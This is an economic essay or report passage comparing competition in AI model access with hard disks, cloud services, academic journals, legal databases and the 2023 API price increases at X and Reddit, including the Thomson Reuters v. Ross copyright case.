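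The price of a gigabyte of disk space fell from roughly $10 in 2000 to about three cents in 2016, a drop of around 30 percent a year. According to Hogg and Bulla, cloud companies' charges for moving data out of their services fell only modestly, although bandwidth and storage had become far cheaper.

Hard drives from all three makers fit the same connectors, so a computer manufacturer could buy from each and shift its orders when one raised its price. Improving flash memory gave buyers another option. By contrast, a cloud customer who wanted to move data out had to pay whatever its current provider charged.

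The economists Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake used the hard disk industry's history to estimate how the number of companies affects innovation. Innovation increased as the number rose from one to about three, and further competitors added little. They concluded that blocking mergers once only three companies remain is about right. This shows that a market with three sellers can serve customers well for a long time, though it doesn't prove that disks were as cheap as they could have been.

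### How AI compares

| | Search | App stores | Cloud | Hard disks | AI model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economies of scale** | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong at the frontier, weaker behind it |
| **Network effects** | Strong | Very strong | Modest | Almost none | Weak so far |
| **Switching costs** | Low, but few people change the default | High | High | Low | Low for individuals, often weeks of work for businesses |
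| **Control of defaults** | Google bought it | Almost complete on iPhones | Partial, through bundled software | None | Partial, through phones and office software |
| **Alternatives** | Weak | Almost none on iPhones | A few large rivals, or a company's own servers | Two other makers, and flash memory | Several closed labs and many open-weight models |
| **What happened to prices** | Free for users, too high for advertisers | 30% commission for years | Mixed, with high returns for the leaders | Fell for two decades | Falling, with advertising since 2026 |

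The most important difference is that AI models lack network effects. A programmer can leave Claude without waiting for others to do the same, but an iPhone owner could not leave Apple's store so easily, because the apps were there. AI customers can also use open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the leading models and can be sold by many companies. None of the three markets that worried regulators had such an alternative.

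Economies of scale are strong in every column, including the one for hard disks, so they can't explain high prices by themselves. The effect of controlling defaults is harder to judge. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of Siri, the iPhone's built-in assistant. Many people may use whichever assistant comes with their phone, even if they could download a better one in a minute. But a business that spends millions of dollars on tokens is unlikely to choose a model because it is the default.

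AI companies could also acquire the features they lack. If ChatGPT attracts more advertisers because it has the most users, OpenAI could spend the ad revenue on default placements, as Google did. Shopping could have a stronger effect. If merchants connect their shops to one assistant because it has the most users, and people choose that assistant because it can buy from the most shops, its owner would be in much the same position as Apple when it charged developers 30 percent.

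## What happened to public knowledge in academic publishing, legal databases and social media

Academic publishers, legal databases and social networks are the closest precedents for what Timcke and others fear from AI companies, because they have charged for knowledge that other people produced, often with public money. Google and Apple, by contrast, mostly charged other businesses to reach customers.

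### Academic journals: large profits without high concentration

A scientist, usually on a university salary or a public grant, writes a paper and sends it to a journal. Other scientists review it without pay. *The Drain of Scientific Publishing* (Beigel, Brockington and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewing took more than 130 million hours in 2020. The publisher organises the review, prepares the text and keeps it online. It has traditionally taken the copyright too, so the scientist's own university has to pay to read the paper.

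*The Oligopoly of Academic Publishers in the Digital Era* (Larivière, Haustein and Mongeon, 2015) traced who published 45 million documents in Web of Science, an index of widely cited journals. In the natural and medical sciences, the five largest publishers' share of papers rose from just over 20 percent in 1973 to 53 percent in 2013. In psychology, it rose from 17 percent in 1995 to 71 percent in 2013. The big publishers grew by starting new journals and buying existing ones.

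Later figures depend on which journals we count. Van Bellen, Alperin and Larivière (2024), in *The oligopoly of academic publishers persists in exclusive database*, put the top five publishers' share at 59 percent of Web of Science papers in 2021. In two broader indexes, their share fell from about 55 percent in 1997 to 37 or 38 percent, because free publishing software helped thousands of small journals start. Those journals put little pressure on Elsevier, the largest publisher, since researchers usually need papers in well-known journals to get promoted.

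Elsevier's parent company earned high margins on scientific publishing, even though the market looks competitive by concentration alone. In 2013 Elsevier published 24.1 percent of papers in the natural and medical sciences, Springer 11.9, Wiley-Blackwell 11.3, the American Chemical Society 3.4 and Taylor & Francis 2.9. Regardless of how the other publishers divided the rest, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was at most about 1,000, compared with more than 4,000 for business spending on AI models. The parent company's operating margin on scientific publishing rose from 30.6 percent in 2006 to 38.9 percent in 2013. Because that margin is what remained after all operating costs, it is much stronger evidence of rent than Anthropic's 85 percent mark-up, which leaves out research costs.

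The index is misleading here because it treats papers as interchangeable. A chemist who needs the results of one experiment can't use a cheaper paper about another. Larivière and colleagues also point out that the library pays, not the reader. Researchers therefore have no reason to read less when the price goes up.

The parent company, now called RELX, reported a return on invested capital of 15.4 percent for 2025 in its *Key financial data*. More than half of its assets are goodwill, the amount it paid for other businesses beyond the value of their separate assets. If a publisher buys a journal at a price that already reflects the journal's high profits, the seller collects the value of those profits up front and the buyer's return looks ordinary.

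### Bundles and secret prices

When journals went online, publishers began selling libraries their whole catalogue in one package, known as a Big Deal. Suppose a medical school would pay $9,000 a year for a surgery journal and $3,000 for a chemistry journal, while a technical university would pay the reverse. If the publisher sells the journals separately, it can earn at most $18,000, by charging $9,000 for each. If it sells them only as a pair, it can charge each university $12,000 and earn $24,000.

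Each university now gets an extra journal but pays the full amount the two journals are worth to it, and it can't save money by dropping the one it hardly uses. Shu, Mongeon and colleagues found in *Is It Such a Big Deal?* that the journal collections of North American university libraries grew almost fivefold between 1986 and 2011, and that bundles lowered the average price per journal. But researchers cited only a fraction of those journals, so the libraries got less value for their money.

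Publishers kept the prices secret through contracts that forbade libraries to tell anyone what they had paid, according to the economist Bergstrom on the LSE Impact Blog (2014). Bergstrom, Courant and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating big deal journal bundles*, got around these contracts by sending freedom-of-information requests to public universities. Elsevier sued in Washington state, claiming its prices were trade secrets, and contested another request in Texas, but the authorities in both states rejected its challenges, according to The Taper's *Weekend Big Deal Longread for Friday, Sept. 13, 2019* (2019).

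Prices in the contracts varied widely between institutions. In 2009 the University of Michigan paid Elsevier about $2.2 million for its bundle, while the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which is similar in size, paid about $1.2 million. The cost of serving them can't explain the $1 million gap, because supplying an online journal to one more university costs almost nothing. Secrecy helped the publisher charge each library close to the most it would pay, because Michigan could not ask for Wisconsin's price without knowing it. The discounts that AI companies negotiate with large customers are similarly hard to compare, but the companies' public price lists at least set an upper limit.

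### How open access moved the bill to authors

Many research funders now require open access, which means that anyone can read a paper for free. Since July 2025, for example, the US National Institutes of Health has required researchers to make the papers it funds freely available as soon as a journal publishes them. Publishers responded by charging authors a fee, called an article processing charge, to publish in journals that are entirely free to read or to make single papers free in journals that still sell subscriptions.

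*Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access* (Matthias, Schares and colleagues, 2026) puts total charges at $15.08 billion from 2019 to 2025, or roughly $2,700 for each of about 5.6 million papers. Adjusted for inflation, yearly charges quadrupled from $0.9 billion to $3.7 billion. The estimate multiplies journals' list prices by the number of open-access papers they published. It ignores discounts and waivers, so authors probably paid less.

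Larivière and colleagues cite estimates that preparing a paper for publication costs $20 to $40 a page, or $200 to $400 for a ten-page paper. Those estimates are old, and a selective journal also has to pay to process the papers it rejects. Still, the difference between these costs and the fees authors pay suggests that many authors are paying more for a journal's reputation than for its work.

Readers have gained a great deal from this change, because anyone with an internet connection can read those 5.6 million papers. But a researcher without a grant may now be unable to publish in the same journals, and Beigel and colleagues report that some pay the charge out of small salaries. Publishers have hardly suffered. In 2025 RELX's scientific division made £1,035 million on revenue of £2,714 million, a margin of 38 percent, almost the same as in 2013. (The two years are not perfectly comparable,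 because RELX now reports its print business separately.)

Libraries have some bargaining power when they are willing to go without a contract. The University of California let its Elsevier contract lapse in 2019 and signed a new one two years later that covered publishing as well as reading. Such contracts reduce the number of separate bills, but the money still goes to the same publishers. In *Big Deal cancellations and scholarly publishing* (2026), every researcher interviewed called the publishing system absurd, and one said that publishers "create dependency".

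Preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal publishes them, offer readers a free alternative. Physicists have shared theirs on a common server since 1991. The five largest publishers' share of physics papers stopped growing at about 35 percent in 2000, the lowest share of any natural science. Larivière and colleagues attribute this partly to preprints and partly to physics societies, which publish strong journals of their own. In Latin America, public universities support most journals, and thousands of these journals charge neither readers nor authors.

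### Legal databases: free opinions, paid search

American court opinions are in the public domain. Private companies began publishing them because there were few official collections in the country's early years. One of these companies, West, became part of Thomson Reuters, and its database, Westlaw, competes mainly with RELX's LexisNexis. Both sell search tools, editors' notes and citators, which tell a lawyer whether later courts have rejected a decision. A lawyer who cites an overturned case may lose because of it, so a citator can be worth far more than the opinion.

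West once kept rivals out by claiming copyright in the page numbers of its printed volumes. Lawyers cited cases by those numbers, so a database without them was of little use in court. In 1986 a federal appeals court sided with West when LexisNexis wanted to include them. In 1998 another appeals court decided that page numbers were not original enough for copyright, which made it easier for new companies to publish usable collections.

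People who know which case they want can now read it for free. Google has offered a free search of court opinions since 2009. Harvard's law library scanned about 40 million pages of American cases, and since 2024 anyone has been able to download the whole collection. CourtListener, a non-profit site, shares court filings that its users have bought from the federal courts' system, which charges ten cents a page.

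Paid legal databases remain profitable even though court opinions are free. Large law firms negotiate their prices privately, so profits are easier to track than prices. RELX's legal division had a profit margin of 23 percent in 2025, up from about 21 percent in 2021, and RELX's *2025 results presentation* gives the division's underlying revenue growth as 9 percent. The margin is well below the 38 percent in scientific publishing. This fits the idea that exclusivity raises profits, since any rival can start from the same opinions but not from the same journal papers. Legal publishers also have to pay their editors, while journals get their reviews for free, which may explain part of the difference.

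Investors think AI could weaken these companies. When RELX published its 2025 results, its shares had fallen 35 percent in a month and 50 percent in a year, according to AJ Bell's *Relx says AI is 'key driver' of business* (2026). Its chief executive replied that AI was helping the company develop products faster (City AM's *Relx reassures as AI fears hit data stocks*). If investors are right, AI will lower the price of access to public legal knowledge, at least for a while.

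### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence tried to compete with Westlaw before ChatGPT existed. Three computer science students from Toronto founded the company to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. Ross had about ten million opinions that nobody owned, but it needed examples of good and bad answers to train the system.

The appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), describes about 25,000 memos that contractors wrote for Ross. Each memo had a legal question and several passages, which the contractors graded from great to irrelevant. They took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short notes in which its editors state a point of law. Ross advertised itself as a replacement for Westlaw, at similar prices, and some law firms switched.

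The 2025 ruling against Ross concerned 2,243 of these headnotes. The appeals court in Philadelphia upheld it on September 29, 2026. The three judges held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that copying them was not fair use because Ross used them for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had "asked the wrong question" at every turn (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on December 2, and Ross plans to appeal to the Supreme Court (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). The company shut down in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued.

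Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. Westlaw's editorial notes generally follow the wording of the court opinions they summarise, so a rival stating the same legal rule may have little choice of words. If copyright covers such statements too readily, the owner of the notes gains some control over the public law they describe.

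What the ruling means for companies like OpenAI is less clear. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks they should worry (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect others to test its reasoning soon.

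Ross could have trained its system without the headnotes, at a higher cost. If writing each question from scratch had taken 20 extra minutes at $60 an hour, the 25,000 memos would have cost another $500,000. A start-up might struggle to raise that, even though the court opinions are free.

### The 2023 price increases at X and Reddit

People write posts on X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit without pay, and volunteers moderate Reddit's communities. The companies host and rank the posts and provide the audience. For years they also let outside programs read posts through an API at little or no charge. Researchers used this access to study public debate, and developers used it to build better apps.

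Academics could search X's archive back to the first posts of 2006 (*This Sample seems to be good enough!*, 2022) until X ended their free access in 2023. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) puts the new price of a million posts a month, previously free to academics, at $5,000. A cheaper plan offered 15,000 posts for $200, or about 1.3 cents each. At the $5,000 rate, a study of ten million posts would cost $50,000.

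Some research stopped. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023), a study of the advertisements the company allowed, lost its access during data collection. A survey that year by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research counted 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Researchers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the survey doesn't show what share of all projects suffered. It also doesn't separate the effect of the price from other causes, such as fear of lawsuits.

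Reddit announced a charge of 24 cents per thousand requests for commercial apps from July 2023. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month:

7,000,000,000 / 1,000 × $0.24 = $1.68 million a month

Reddit's new charge for access to its data would have cost the app Apollo about $20 million a year. Apollo's developer, Christian Selig, put the cost at $2.50 a month for an average user, about twenty times what he estimated Reddit earned from each of its own users. He closed the app, and several competitors closed too. Thousands of Reddit communities shut for two days or longer in protest, but Reddit kept its price. It left limited access free for non-commercial use but cut off Pushshift, an archive many researchers had relied on.

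Both companies complained that AI developers were taking valuable text for free, and Reddit has since sold licences to some of them. The charges are therefore a case of closure and the best support so far for Timcke's argument. Selig had built a business on a cheap API, and he had about a month between learning the new price and having to pay it. He could not buy the same posts from anyone else.

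People can move to other networks, but researchers can't find ten years of X's conversations there. European law has been more useful to researchers because it requires very large platforms to give those who qualify access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

### Why rival models are closer substitutes than rival journals

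A developer who builds an app on Claude is in a better position than Selig was, because OpenAI, Google and many hosts of open-weight models sell something similar. These models are trained on much of the same public text, so they can answer many of the same questions, whereas a reader who needs a particular paper can't get it from another journal.

Suppose a university would pay $10,000 a year for either of two journals. The journals contain different papers, so having both is worth $20,000, and each publisher can charge $10,000 whatever the other does. The university would also pay $10,000 a year for either of two AI models, but adding a second is worth only $500 more because it can do mostly the same things as the first. By the outside-option formula, neither seller can charge more than $500 if they compete and we ignore the cost of computing.

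Now suppose that access to a publisher's medical papers makes a model worth $3,000 more:

| What the university can buy | Value of one alone | Value of both | Most each seller can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two journals | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Two models trained on the same text | $10,000 | $10,500 | $500 |
| Two models, only one with the medical papers | $13,000 or $10,000 | $13,500 | $3,500 or $500 |
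| Two models, both with the medical papers | $13,000 | $13,500 | $500 |

If only one company has the papers, it can charge the university for the whole improvement, but if both have them, the university keeps the $3,000. A licence's effect on prices therefore depends more on whether other developers can get one than on whether AI companies pay for text at all.

Exclusivity also lasts much longer in publishing than in AI. Copyright in a paper generally lasts until 70 years after the last surviving author's death, while open-weight models catch up with the leading closed models within months. Publishing in a famous journal also helps a scientist's career in a way that using a famous model does not.

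The people who use AI models and journals may not be the ones who pay for them. An employee may choose the most expensive model because her employer gets the bill, much as a researcher uses journals without seeing the library's invoice. But an employer can tell its staff to use a cheaper model for routine work, whereas a library can't offer a chemist a cheaper version of the paper she needs.

### What would make AI more like journals

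Exclusive licences would be the most direct way for one AI company to keep text from its rivals. An exclusive licence to one newspaper's archive would matter little, because other newspapers report most of the same events. But if one company bought exclusive rights to Elsevier's papers, its rivals would have no equivalent text on many experiments. They could still learn the findings from open papers and abstracts, but they might lack the methods and tables that a chemist needs.

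Companies can also keep their own data to themselves. X now belongs to the same group as the Grok models, and in 2025 it banned outside developers from using its posts to train large models. This could give Grok an advantage on questions about recent news, though it would hardly help with questions about programming. Publishers are in a stronger position. Van Bellen and colleagues note that publishers are building language-model tools trained partly on their own collections, and Thomson Reuters has used its headnotes to train a Westlaw search tool. The companies that already own journals and legal databases may therefore also produce the AI products that most resemble them.

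The largest change would come if AI companies stopped publishing what their models discover. When OpenAI posted its mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, every competitor could learn from them. If OpenAI had kept the proofs secret and sold the answers through its own model, customers would have had no other supplier until someone else solved the same problems.

Such a monopoly would be weaker than copyright in one respect, because secrecy does not stop a rival from finding the result independently. A competing model might find a mathematical proof within months. A drug result that depends on a three-year clinical trial is much harder to reproduce, because even a better model would have to wait for results from patients.
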